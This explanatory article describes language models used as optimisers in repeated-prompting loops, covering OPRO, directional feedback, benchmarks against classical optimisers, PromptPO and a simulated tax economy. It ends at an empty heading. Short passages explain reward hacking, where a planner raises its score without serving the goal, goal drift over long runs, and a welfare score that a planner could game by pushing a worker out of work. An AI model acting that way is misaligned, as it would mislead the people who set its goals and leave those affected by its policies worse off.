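# Can language models optimise outcomes for a population through repeated prompting, and how do such loops drift?

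## What is a prompt-based feedback loop, and what does it mean to optimise a population?

A prompt-based feedback loop is a way of improving something by repeatedly asking a language model for a better version. The model proposes a candidate, people or a simulator try it and score it, and the score goes into the model's next prompt. The candidate may be as small as the wording of one instruction, or it may be a tax schedule, a rulebook or a level of lockdown, in which case the score describes what happened to a whole population.

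A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the program predicts text well. In a prompt-based loop, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, changes from round to round. The prompt and answer together must fit into the context window, which Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes as a "working memory" separate from the training data. According to the same page, the newest of Anthropic's Claude models have room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but accuracy and recall fall as the text grows longer.

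### One round, step by step

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) describes a simple loop for planning lockdowns. The prompt casts the model as Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people, and gives the guiding principle that the city should stay open unless case numbers clearly justify restrictions. It then lists last week's case count and shutdown level, followed by the same two figures for each of five remembered weeks. The model has to return a forecast for the coming week without any shutdown, a shutdown level between 0 and 100 per cent, a second forecast under that level, and a sentence or two of reasoning. In the worked example, the city has just reported one case in Week 6, and the model keeps the shutdown at 0 and forecasts three cases. A simulator of disease spread then runs for seven days under the chosen level. The new figures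 are added to the memory for the next prompt, and the loop repeats every week until the simulated year ends.

In symbols, let x_i be the candidate from round i and y_i its score. Before round t the history is

H_t = {(x_i, y_i) : i < t}.

The model M draws the next candidate from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the history,

x_t ~ M( · | goal, H_t),

and the trial gives a score

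y_t = f(x_t) + noise,

where f(x) is the result that candidate x would get on average. The new pair joins the history and round t + 1 begins. In the first round the history is empty, so x_1 reflects only the stated goal and the model's prior, which is whatever the model favours before it has seen any result from the task.

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, write the history in the same way, and OPRO, the method from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has the same structure. In the loop that Chan and Mora Jimenez study, a model with frozen weights gets 20 attempts to choose settings for retraining a neural network that approximates equations from physics. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the network, so the order of the attempts does not affect f, and scores from different rounds are comparable.

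An epidemic cannot be reset between trials of different policies. If the mayor left the city open in week 10, more people are infectious in week 11, so a 30 per cent shutdown will lead to a different case count than it would have a week earlier. The results recorded in a population loop's history can therefore reflect both how good a policy is and when the planner tried it.

The model also does not always receive the full history. Guo and Tsai (2023), in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, use the entire conversation as the prompt and cut off the earliest parts once it exceeds the token limit. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan draw the mayor's five remembered weeks at random, with weights that favour recent ones. A week has about 37 per cent of the weight of one ten weeks more recent. Either way, the prompt can omit an instructive early result, and the model then cannot learn from it.

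### How this differs from training

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that improve models through written feedback and sorts them by when the feedback takes effect. A comment in the prompt that step 3 of a calculation contains an error can redirect the answer in progress, but it leaves the model unchanged for the next task. If a developer instead trains the model on judgements such as "answer A is better than answer B", the weights change, which affects every later conversation. A stored memory can extend the first kind of feedback beyond a single episode, but the lesson is still stored as text, so deleting the history returns the model to how it behaved in the first round.

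Editing an agent's instructions instead of its weights has practical advantages. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) points out that the weights of many deployed agents are frozen, inaccessible behind a paid interface or too expensive to update, while their instructions remain editable. In public policy, text also lets a council inspect a proposed rule before it takes effect. The drawback is that everything the loop learns has to pass through a few lines of text, which may give little evidence about what to change. The same paper notes that an agent takes many actions before it fails, and the final failure does not reveal which of them to change. Similarly, if a tax code with twenty provisions produces one disappointing number at the end of the year, that number does not show which provision to revise.

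### What a population adds

Unlike a neural network, people change their behaviour in response to a new policy, and their response is part of the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, a problem well known in the study of policy-making that machine learning had neglected. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. Similarly, each candidate policy x produces its own population D(x), so data collected under the old policy may not show how people will behave under the new one. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and followers then adapt. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this model for taxation, with a planner that sets taxes as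 the leader.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan built the public's response into their simulator as something they could switch on and off. The rate at which the disease spreads is a product of four terms:

β = β_0 · b · g · ε.

Here β_0 is the transmission rate without any reaction. The term g = 1 − 0.8G is the effect of government, where G is the shutdown level between 0 and 1, so a complete shutdown cuts transmission by 80 per cent. The term ε is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, drawn anew each day. The term b represents voluntary caution. In one version of the world, b always equals 1 and people ignore the disease unless the mayor acts. In the other, b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C), where C is the recent number of reported cases per day, so at 2,000 cases a day people halve transmission on their own. Suppose a planner in this second world orders a 50 per cent shutdown near the peak and cases fall. The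 history contains only the shutdown level and the new case count, which do not show how much of the fall came from the order and how much from frightened citizens who would have stayed at home anyway.

People also fare differently under the same policy. Suppose policy A leaves three households with a well-being of 10, 10 and 1, while policy B leaves each of them with 6. Switching from A to B hurts two households and helps one, so the Pareto principle, which approves a change only if it benefits everyone, cannot rank the two policies. Most public policies hurt some groups to benefit others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, so the principle usually cannot rank the policies a planner has to choose between.

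A loop that reports one score needs a welfare function to combine the outcomes, W(U_1(x), …, U_n(x)), where U_i(x) is the utility of individual i under policy x. If W adds up the utilities, as utilitarians propose, policy A wins by 21 to 18. If W takes the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off household, policy B wins by 6 to 1. A continuum of functions lies between these two. One of them adds the square roots of the utilities, so each further unit counts for less the better off a household already is. It gives 7.32 for A and 7.35 for B, nearly a tie.

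The people who set up the loop have to choose which function to optimise, because running more rounds cannot show which one is right. They also have to assume that a score of 6 means the same in every household, a comparison that Hicks, Kaldor and other economists of the 1930s tried to avoid. A planner that optimises well will produce the outcomes favoured by whichever function they chose.

The choice also affects how much the planner can learn. The encyclopedia compares the distributions of well-being (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). If the planner's score were the minimum, all three would score 1, and its history would give it no reason to prefer the third to the first, although two people are better off in the third and nobody is worse off.

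### Four rounds of an invented loop

Suppose a town council wants its worst-off residents to live in warm homes. A planner sets a heating subsidy as a percentage of every household's bill, paid from a fixed budget that also funds repairs to the town's worst housing. After each winter month, the council asks a few dozen households to rate the comfort of their homes from 0 to 100, and the average rating becomes the score in the next prompt. Owners of large houses respond to the subsidy by turning up the heating, so the subsidy costs more and less is left for repairs. For simplicity, the months are equally cold and no effect carries over from one to the next.

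| Round | Subsidy | Reported score | True average comfort | True comfort of the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 51 | 50 | 34 |
| 2 | 40% | 54 | 56 | 42 |
| 3 | 60% | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| 4 | 80% | 61 | 55 | 31 |

The prompt contains the subsidies and the reported scores. Neither the planner nor the council has access to the last two columns. The best subsidy is 80 per cent by the reported score, 60 per cent by the true average, and 40 per cent for the people the council had in mind.

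The loop ends at 80 per cent with a reported gain of ten points over round 1, but the true gain is five, and a subsidy of 60 per cent would have brought eight. This is partly due to luck. The survey in round 4 happened to reach unusually contented households, and the loop selected the highest score, which reflected their contentment as well as the policy's merit. This is called **fitting noise**, which means that the loop keeps a candidate because of chance errors in its score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study loops that keep a change whenever it scores better. They call the gap between the score used for selection and the accuracy on fresh cases "inflation". In the example, if the true average stands in for accuracy on fresh cases, the final policy's inflation is six points.

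A held-out test, which evaluates the candidate on cases that played no part in choosing it, can expose the gap. A candidate is overfitted if it improves more on the cases used for selection than on new ones. Repeated trials shrink the error but take time and money, so searches tend to limit them. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which uses a loop to write rulebooks for simulated agents, averages each score over two runs during the search and over ten for the final figures.

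It is hard to tell from the table how much the planner contributed to the result. It raised the subsidy three times, each time after the score had gone up, except in round 2, when it had only one score to go on. This is consistent with learning from the scores, but a planner that ignored them could also have written 20, 40, 60, 80 by continuing the pattern. A planner is **neglecting the reported score** if its next candidate would have been much the same with different scores. To test for this, the council could rewrite the history so that the 20 per cent subsidy has a score of 61 and the 80 per cent subsidy a score of 51, and then ask for a fifth proposal. A planner that uses the scores should move back towards low subsidies. Chan and Mora Jimenez apply this kind of test by reassigning scores among a model's past attempts.

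Neglect may come from copying text in the prompt as well as from a strong prior. *Feedback That Backfires*, a 2026 paper on small language models, reports that the models became more likely to repeat a failed software command once the prompt contained the command and its error message.

Even with perfect surveys and an attentive planner, the council would not get what it wants. The loop would settle near 60 per cent, where average comfort peaks but the worst-off are colder than at 40 per cent. **Leaving the goal** means that the loop moves towards something other than what the people who set it up want. Here this happens because the score measured the wrong thing from the first round. Raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal is called reward hacking, and a planner can do it without ill intent, simply by being good at raising its score.

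A planner can also stray from its goal when the score measures that goal well. Over a long run, the prompt fills up with past decisions, complaints and remarks about the budget. The planner may then start proposing whatever keeps spending steady, even though the prompt still begins with the instruction to keep the worst-off warm. This is goal drift, a change over time in what an agent pursues while its instructions stay the same. Four rounds are too few to reveal it, so a council would have to compare proposals from round 40 or 400 with the original instruction. It would have little reason to check if the scores had held up.

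## Can a language model improve on its own scored attempts?

A language model can often improve on its own scored attempts, but how much depends on what it has to write. The gains are most reliable when it writes short texts or programs. When it writes lists of raw numbers, older optimisation methods do better than the model, and so did random guessing in one recent comparison.

### OPRO and its three tasks

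Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) in 2023. Its prompt contains a description of the task in ordinary language, a list of earlier solutions and their scores from worst to best, and an instruction to write a new solution that scores higher. To save space, the list usually contains only the 20 best solutions so far. The loop sends the same prompt eight times per step and scores all the answers, which makes progress steadier than using a single answer.

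The loop did worse when the prompt listed solutions from best to worst or in random order, perhaps because text near the end of a prompt has more influence on the output. It also did worse when the prompt kept the original order but left out the scores. This suggests the scores themselves helped, although reassigning them among the solutions would be a stricter test.

In the first task, the model had to fit a straight line, y = wx + b, to 50 points. The prompt included earlier pairs of w and b with their errors, but not the formula for the error. Every run started from five random pairs, with both numbers between 10 and 20. GPT-4 needed 4 steps on average when the true w and b were 15 and 14, but 50 when they were 36 and −1, far outside the starting range.

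The second task was the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. All three models found the best route in all five problems with 10 points, but in none of the problems with 50 points. On the 50-point problems, GPT-4's routes were on average 11 per cent longer than the best route, compared with 9.8 per cent for farthest insertion, a simple rule that adds one point to the route at a time. The routes from Google's text-bison were 220 per cent longer.

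OPRO's main use was to write prompts for other models. Each candidate was an instruction that accompanied grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K benchmark, and its score was the percentage of training questions that a second model answered correctly. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2 per cent on the test questions, compared with 71.8 per cent for "Let's think step by step", a well-known instruction written by people.

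To test whether the repeated feedback mattered, the researchers asked for 50 instructions at once, giving the model only the starting instruction and its score. None beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which had a test accuracy of 60.8 per cent. With repeated feedback, the model had produced "Let's do the math!" by the fifth step, after about 40 proposals, and its test accuracy was 76.3 per cent.

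Similar instructions can score very differently, which makes the search harder. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 per cent. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with the instruction that scored 71.8 per cent, scored only 49.4 per cent. A model cannot predict such differences from the meaning of the words, so it has to test the candidates.

Yang and colleagues report that the loop's accuracy on training questions was often 5 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on test questions. The training sets were small. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, each training score came from at most 50 questions. The researchers suggest using more training questions and stopping earlier.

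Overfitting does less harm if it inflates every candidate's score equally. Suppose instruction A scores 85 in training and 70 on the test, while B scores 80 and 65. Both look 15 points better than they are, but A is still the right choice. If B scored 75 on the test, choosing A would be wrong. In two experiments with a separate validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, so Yang and colleagues did not use a validation set in their main experiments. A council whose policy scores were all equally inflated might pick a good policy but still promise too much from it.

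The researchers also tried showing the model questions that had been answered wrongly under earlier instructions, instead of random examples. The results were similar. They concluded that the errors alone did not give the model enough information about their cause.

### Telling the model which way to change

Feedback that shows how to change the next attempt is more useful than a list of errors. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) calls this **directional feedback** and illustrates it with a cup of coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional, because the maker then knows to make the next cup cooler. The complaint that the temperature is not quite right is non-directional, because it identifies the problem but not whether to heat or cool the coffee. A rating of 4 out of 10 identifies neither the problem nor the change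 needed.

In mathematics, the derivative of a function provides directional feedback. One of OPRO's failures shows why this can matter. The task was to minimise the function

f(x, y) = (20 − x)² + (y − x²)²,

which has its lowest value, 0, at x = 20 and y = 400. The runs started with both numbers between 10 and 20 and often got stuck near (0, 0). The value there is 400, a large improvement on the 8,200 at (10, 10). From (0, 0), a move to (5, 5) raises the value to 625, although it leads towards the solution. The way down is a narrow curved valley through points such as (5, 25), where the value is 225, and a short list of scores gives little hint of it. The derivative does better. At (0, 0) it shows that x should rise, and at (1, 0) that both x and y should.

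Nie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four functions of two variables, including one from the same family as this example. Each run had 10 steps. When the prompt gave only the earlier values, GPT-4 made gradual progress, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum. Both did better when the prompt included the derivative, and they finished about as well as gradient descent, a standard method that follows the derivative downhill. Telling the models only which of the two variables to change also helped, especially GPT-4.

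A model can try to produce its own directional feedback when none is available. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used a separate request to have the model study the history and suggest how to change the input. This worked better than giving it only the values, but less well than giving it the true derivative. The researchers also had to avoid functions with their minimum at (0, 0), because the models were quick to guess that point whatever the problem, and a lucky guess would have looked like successful optimisation.

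Another experiment optimised an instruction for writing poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. The feedback gave each line's syllable count and whether to raise or lower it. The share of correct lines rose for all four syllable targets. However, the loop rejected any new instruction that lowered the score, so the steady rise does not show how much the feedback contributed. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of a score alone.

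People affected by a policy can give directional feedback as well, but they may disagree about the direction. In the heating example, owners of large houses might ask for a higher subsidy and tenants of damp flats for more repairs. If x is the subsidy, the direction that improves welfare depends on

dW/dx = Σ_i (∂W/∂U_i) · (dU_i/dx).

The first factor is household i's weight in the welfare function, which is the same for every household under a sum of utilities and zero for all but the worst-off under the minimum. The second is how much household i would gain from a slightly higher subsidy. A planner that follows the most frequent complaint is therefore using a welfare function that nobody chose.

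### Comparisons with classical optimisers

OPRO's creators did not expect it to beat specialised software on numerical problems, and more recent experiments still show a large gap. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three newer models in an OPRO-style loop with classical methods, including evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary good candidates and discard bad ones. The comparison used four standard functions with 2, 5 or 10 variables. In each run, a method could try 8 candidates at the start and 8 in each of 200 rounds, or 1,608 in total.

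The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a run achieved,

r = (f_init − f_best) / (f_init − f_opt),

where f_init is the best value at the start, f_best the best value found and f_opt the true minimum. A run that gets nowhere has r = 0, and one that finds the minimum has r = 1. The table gives the averages over all four functions.

| Method | 2 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
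|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Particle swarm | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Differential evolution | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.883 |
| Random search | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.896 | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.529 |

Random search, which ignores all earlier results, had a higher average than every language model at every size. On the easiest function, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 0.999 with two variables to 0.200 with ten. Of the 180 language-model runs, 22 stagnated, meaning they achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Sixteen of these were Qwen3.5 runs. Language-model runs took between 12 and 30 minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for a classical method.

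Zhang and colleagues switched off the reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 and set GPT-5-mini to its minimum reasoning level, so the models had to write down numbers with little or no reasoning first. A model that reasons at length, or writes and runs an optimisation program, could do much better. The comparison still shows that a long list of scored attempts is not enough to make a language model a good numerical optimiser.

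Another study let the models reason and gave them the formula as well. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, took their main problem from wireless networks, where an engineer divides a fixed amount of power among K channels. It has the same mathematical form as dividing a fixed sum of money P among K households. If household i has income f_i and receives x_i, the task is to maximise

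Σ_i log₂(1 + x_i/f_i), with x_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i x_i ≤ P.

An extra pound adds more to this total in a poor household than in a rich one, so the best solution raises the lowest incomes to a common level. Engineers call this water-filling. If three units are shared among households with incomes of 1, 2 and 6, the households receive 2, 1 and 0, and the two poorest both end up with 3.

OpenAI's o4-mini gave a valid answer in about half of the cases with 90 channels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed above half up to 170 channels, but from 190 on it never found the optimum in a single attempt. Many wrong answers followed the right pattern but slightly exceeded the budget. In one example, o4-mini's figures added up to 60.45 against a budget of 60. With more channels, the most common mistake was a list with too many or too few numbers.

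Feedback helped with such mistakes. Guo and Bereyhi allowed up to five attempts and told the model what was wrong, for instance that its total exceeded the budget. Gemini then gave valid answers in over 90 per cent of cases with 200 channels, and o4-mini in over half of cases with up to 130. These models had more information than those in OPRO, since they were given the formula and specific corrections as well as scores. But a conventional program solves the problem exactly, typically within milliseconds.

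### Policies written as code

A model can write a program that chooses the numbers instead of choosing each one itself, and the loop can then improve the program. This approach competes with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, such as a level of lockdown for each state of an epidemic.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, call their version PromptPO. It gives Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of what the policy can observe, what it can do and how the simulator calculates the reward, but not how actions change the environment. The model first writes a function that summarises a trial run, and then ten candidate policies. The simulator tries all ten, and the model receives the results of the best one and writes a few sentences comparing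 it with earlier attempts. This comparison and the best policies from all previous rounds go into the prompt for the next ten candidates.

PromptPO matched or beat the best standard method in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 of them it needed less than a tenth as many interactions with the simulator. In one environment, a simulated Covid-19 pandemic, the policy chose among four stages of lockdown to balance health and the economy. PromptPO used that simulator more than 60 times as efficiently as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PromptPO's policies were simple rules, which it refined from round to round.

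Part of this advantage comes from the model's prior knowledge. Reinforcement learning started from a random policy, while Gemini had been trained on a great deal of text about epidemics, robots and programming. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill defend the comparison by arguing that practitioners can choose between the two approaches. However, many of the test environments are public, so Gemini's training data may have included them or their solutions. In one case Gemini reproduced a maze's layout from the published documentation, so the researchers had to build a new maze.

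NoiseWorld, also created for the study, is a set of random grids with unexplained obstacles that the model could not have seen before. PromptPO did as well as reinforcement learning there, but its best policies were among the ten sensible programs it tried in the first round, before it had received any feedback. In the new maze and several robot tasks, however, the policies improved after feedback. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its results, unless it can be compared with the first-round score.

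In two of the five NoiseWorld grids, a policy could earn the reward only if it visited two special cells in the right order before reaching the goal. Neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning discovered this hidden condition. Once the prompt mentioned the condition, PromptPO wrote a policy that met it.

PromptPO did worst in MuJoCo, where a policy moves simulated bodies by setting the turning force at each joint. It trailed reinforcement learning in four of the six tasks. It did much better when its actions were movements of a robot arm's hand, needing fewer interactions than reinforcement learning in all four tasks. Both kinds of task involve continuous movement, but it is easier to reason in words about moving a hand to the left than about the force on an elbow.

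Other experiments with code show a similar advantage, with limits. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model without a loop scored 0.651 on CO-Bench, a benchmark of 36 kinds of practical problem where a score of 1 matches the best known solutions. FunSearch and EoH, two loops in which a language model revises programs according to their results, scored about 0.84, and a well-tuned classical solver scored 0.797. EoH scored only 0.45 on HeuriGym, a benchmark of less familiar problems from science and engineering where 1 stands for expert performance. The programs also broke problem constraints more often than the classical solver did.

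This pattern probably arises because prior knowledge can narrow a search among texts or programs far more than a search among numbers. A model that has read about epidemics can propose tightening restrictions when hospitals fill up, and can skip policies that are unlikely to work. It can't use what it has read to guess that the seventh of ten abstract variables should be −2.13. It has to work that out from the scores, which gets harder with each extra variable.

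On this evidence, a prompt-based loop is better suited to writing a rulebook, or a tax schedule with a few brackets, than to setting separate grants for 200 districts. The planner could still set the grants by proposing a formula and having a program do the arithmetic. Water-filling takes only a few lines of code and works as well for 200 districts as for three.

A model can also advise a conventional optimiser. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, language models chose from a short list of options how far a simple search algorithm should jump next. They achieved about 50 per cent of the possible improvement on average, compared with 44 per cent for the best controller trained for the purpose and 42 per cent for a fixed jump size.

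### Choices in setting up the loop

Despite such results, few developers were using these loops in 2025, when a survey found that only 9 per cent of AI agent systems used any automated design, even simple help with prompts. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), who cite the survey in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, suspect that the loops are hard to set up. They tested three decisions that published work seldom discusses.

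One factor is the code the model starts from. In two data-science competitions, the researchers asked a model to improve code written either as a single block or as several functions. In a competition about a fictional spaceship, the version with several functions beat 86.6 per cent of human entries and the single block beat 72.7 per cent. In a competition about house prices, the single block did better, beating 75.6 per cent of entries compared with 54.6 per cent for the divided version. These figures are for the best of five runs. The two versions had almost identical average accuracy on the spaceship task, so some of the difference may be luck.

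Another choice is how long to wait before revising a candidate. On eight Atari video games, the loop either revised its program after every move or collected a longer stretch of play first. Waiting worked better in four games and immediate revision in the other four. A tax planner faces the same choice, because a reform may look costly after a month and useful after three years.

The third is how many separate examples to show the model at once. Tests on eight reasoning tasks compared updates using 1, 3 or 5 examples. One example gave the best test accuracy on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on the remaining two. Larger batches often sped up early progress but did not reliably produce a better final prompt.

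The choices also affect one another. In another experiment, the loop improved the software that lets a model work as an agent on a computer. Depending on the settings, the resulting agent solved between 5 and 12 of 15 test tasks. On a second benchmark, the settings that had produced the score of 12 led to only 4 of 15 tasks solved, while a different combination led to the best score, 6. Chance could explain some of these differences because there were so few tasks, but an engineer who tried only one combination could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the loop works.

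An engineer can test eighteen combinations in a simulation. A council cannot repeat the same winter eighteen times, so it would have to adopt settings that worked elsewhere. Nie and colleagues examined whether this is possible for the amount of evidence in a prompt. If the prompt covers B cases with L recorded steps each, its length is roughly

C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step · L),

where c_code is the length of the current program, c_task the length of a case description and c_step the length of one recorded step. For a fixed C, more cases leave room for fewer steps of each. On one set of tasks, a good choice was to make L about two-thirds of c_task/c_step, which came to 8 steps. On a set of software engineering tasks with much longer descriptions, the same rule gave 51 steps, and the result was within 0.008 of the best of three options at every prompt length. Transfer in the other direction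 was less reliable. At one prompt length, the rule led to a score of 0.441 when another option would have reached 0.626.

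## How well does a language model set taxes for a simulated society?

In a simulated economy of 100 workers, a small language model found a tax schedule that scored almost twice as high as the US federal one. A search starting from the model's schedule then found a similar one that scored higher. Karten and colleagues built the simulation, called the LLM Economist, to test whether a planner can learn to set income taxes entirely through its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, plays both the planner and the workers.

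### The planner and the workers

The economy is a Stackelberg game, so the planner moves first and the workers respond. The planner announces tax rates and has to keep them for a whole tax year. The workers then choose their hours, each looking after their own interests. If l_i*(τ) is worker i's best choice of hours under tax schedule τ, the planner is looking for

τ* = argmax_τ W(τ, l_1*(τ), …, l_N*(τ)).

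The planner would go wrong if it assumed that people work the same hours whatever the tax rate. Suppose someone earns £20 an hour, works 40 hours a week and pays 20 per cent tax, or £160 a week. If the rate rises to 60 per cent, they pay £480 in the first week. If they later cut back to 10 hours, they pay £120, less than before the reform. A planner scored on revenue would therefore keep the higher rate if it measured revenue after one week, but reject it if it waited until the worker had cut their hours.

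Each simulated worker has a fixed skill s_i, which acts as an hourly wage, and works between 0 and 100 hours a week. Income before tax is z_i = s_i · l_i. The government shares out all the tax equally, so income after tax is

ẑ_i = z_i − T(z_i) + (1/N) Σ_j T(z_j).

Even a flat tax redistributes income because everyone receives an equal rebate. Under a 20 per cent tax, three people earning $10,000, $40,000 and $250,000 pay $2,000, $8,000 and $50,000. Each gets $20,000 back, which leaves the poorest $18,000 better off and the richest $30,000 worse off.

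Karten and colleagues drew the workers' skills from a curve fitted to incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker also has a persona, a few sentences in the prompt about age, occupation and attitude to tax. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The personas match the census on each trait separately but only roughly in combination, so the simulation could have the right shares of nurses and people over 60 but the wrong share of nurses over 60.

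The workers' utility has two versions. The "isoelastic" version is

u = (ẑ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ · l^δ,

where η sets how quickly extra income loses its value and the last term is the burden of working. The "bounded" version also subtracts a fixed penalty if the worker is dissatisfied with the tax system, which the model decides in character. In one example, the entrepreneur keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and pays about 22 per cent overall, below a limit of 25. The entrepreneur still thinks the government wastes money, but the verdict is "satisfied".

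The planner's score is the welfare function

W = Σ_i u_i / z_i.

An extra unit of utility therefore counts ten times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $200,000. This favours the poor, but it also means that workers who cut their hours raise their own weight by lowering their income. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis from the same project, prints the code for the score, which divides each worker's utility by their income or by 1, whichever is larger. Utility in the thesis is income after tax minus the burden of working. Someone who stopped working and lived on a $20,000 rebate would add 20,000 to the score, while someone with an income of $50,000 and a utility of 40,000 would add 0.8. In principle, a planner could raise the score enormously by driving one person out of work. There is no sign that this happened in the runs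 of Karten and colleagues, where the distribution of incomes before tax stayed stable.

### What the planner sees and does

At the start of each tax year, the planner's prompt contains histograms of incomes and utilities, a moving average of the welfare score, and the best tax schedules so far with their scores. The planner replies with a change to the rate in each of the seven US federal tax brackets. No rate can move by more than 20 percentage points at a time, to prevent unrealistic jumps. The search starts from either a flat tax or the US schedule.

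The prompt first encourages the planner to explore by trying a variety of rates, and later to exploit by settling on the schedule with the highest score. The planner has to infer from the scores whether to raise or lower each rate. The workers get more help, because their prompts can include directional feedback, for example that working less reduced their utility and so they should work more than 10 hours.

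A standard run lasts 3,000 steps and a tax year lasts 128, so the planner sets taxes only about 23 times. That is very few trials to search over seven numbers, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, language models did worse than random search on numerical problems. Karten and colleagues did not test 23 random tax schedules, so it is hard to tell how much of the planner's success required a language model.

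### Giving people time to adapt

Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year to find out how long the workers need to respond to new taxes. The last column below shows welfare as a percentage of the best possible. The number of tax years is calculated from the other figures.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years (approx.) | Welfare, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3 |
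| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0 |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0 |

Another measurement supports the choice of 128 steps. Just after a tax change, the workers' utility rose by more than 2,000 units per step on average, as they found better hours. Within 120 steps, the changes were no larger than noise. A score recorded after 8 steps therefore measures workers who are still adjusting.

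However, the runs with short tax years were also much shorter overall. With 8-step years, the workers had only 310 steps to learn, compared with 6,000 in the longest runs, and this alone could have kept welfare low. The number of attempts the planner had is a less likely explanation, since the planner had 39 in the shortest run and only 23 in one of the two best. Running every setting for 6,000 steps would have separated the effect of tax-year length from that of run length.

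There is also a theoretical reason to let workers settle before revising taxes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) discusses systems that learn by playing against an adversary. If the adversary adapts fully before each of the system's updates, the system is the leader in a Stackelberg game. If both update at the same rate, they play a simultaneous-move game, which has a different solution. Similarly, a planner that revises taxes too early may converge on the wrong schedule, and more rounds would not correct this.

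The AI Economist, a 2022 forerunner, used reinforcement learning instead of prompts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its workers practised under random taxes before the planner joined in, so they had already learned to respond to many different schedules. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a later experiment with the same simulated world, the planner changed taxes every 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode while the workers were still learning. The planner's scores could therefore improve because it set better taxes or because the workers became more skilled.

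A government would probably have to wait much longer than the simulation suggests to see how people respond to a tax change. In the LLM Economist, skills never change and workers can adjust their hours at once, while real people also respond to taxes by retraining, moving or retiring early.

### How much the instructions mattered

Karten and colleagues also removed parts of the planner's prompt. Welfare reached 84.9 per cent of the optimum with the instructions to explore and to exploit, 77.9 per cent without the instruction to explore, and 63.0 per cent without the instruction to exploit. Removing the instruction to exploit lowered welfare more, even though exploiting is the simpler skill. The planner can do it by copying the best schedule from its prompt, which a line of ordinary code could also do.

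The results of both experiments are given as a single percentage for each setting, with no range over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Repeating the runs would have been practical. In a speed test with 100 workers on eight graphics processors, the simulation completed a step every four seconds, and at that speed a standard run takes about three hours and 20 minutes.

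Karten and colleagues also do not explain how they found the optimum for their larger population, so "90 per cent" may mean 90 per cent of the best result they knew of. In tests with two workers and two tax brackets, Kleiner found the optimum by trying every combination of tax rates and working hours in steps of 10, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. With 100 workers and three brackets, the same search would have 11¹⁰³ combinations, a number with 108 digits.

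In Kleiner's small test, the best schedule taxed the lower bracket at 100 per cent and the upper one at 0, and both workers did best by working 60 hours. If both workers earn more than the lower bracket covers, they pay the same tax, get it all back through the rebate, and keep everything they earn from an extra hour, so the schedule is less harsh than it looks. The model came close to this solution, although the workers often chose 65 hours. It can evidently find an unusual schedule when there are only two rates to set.

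### The comparison with Saez's formula

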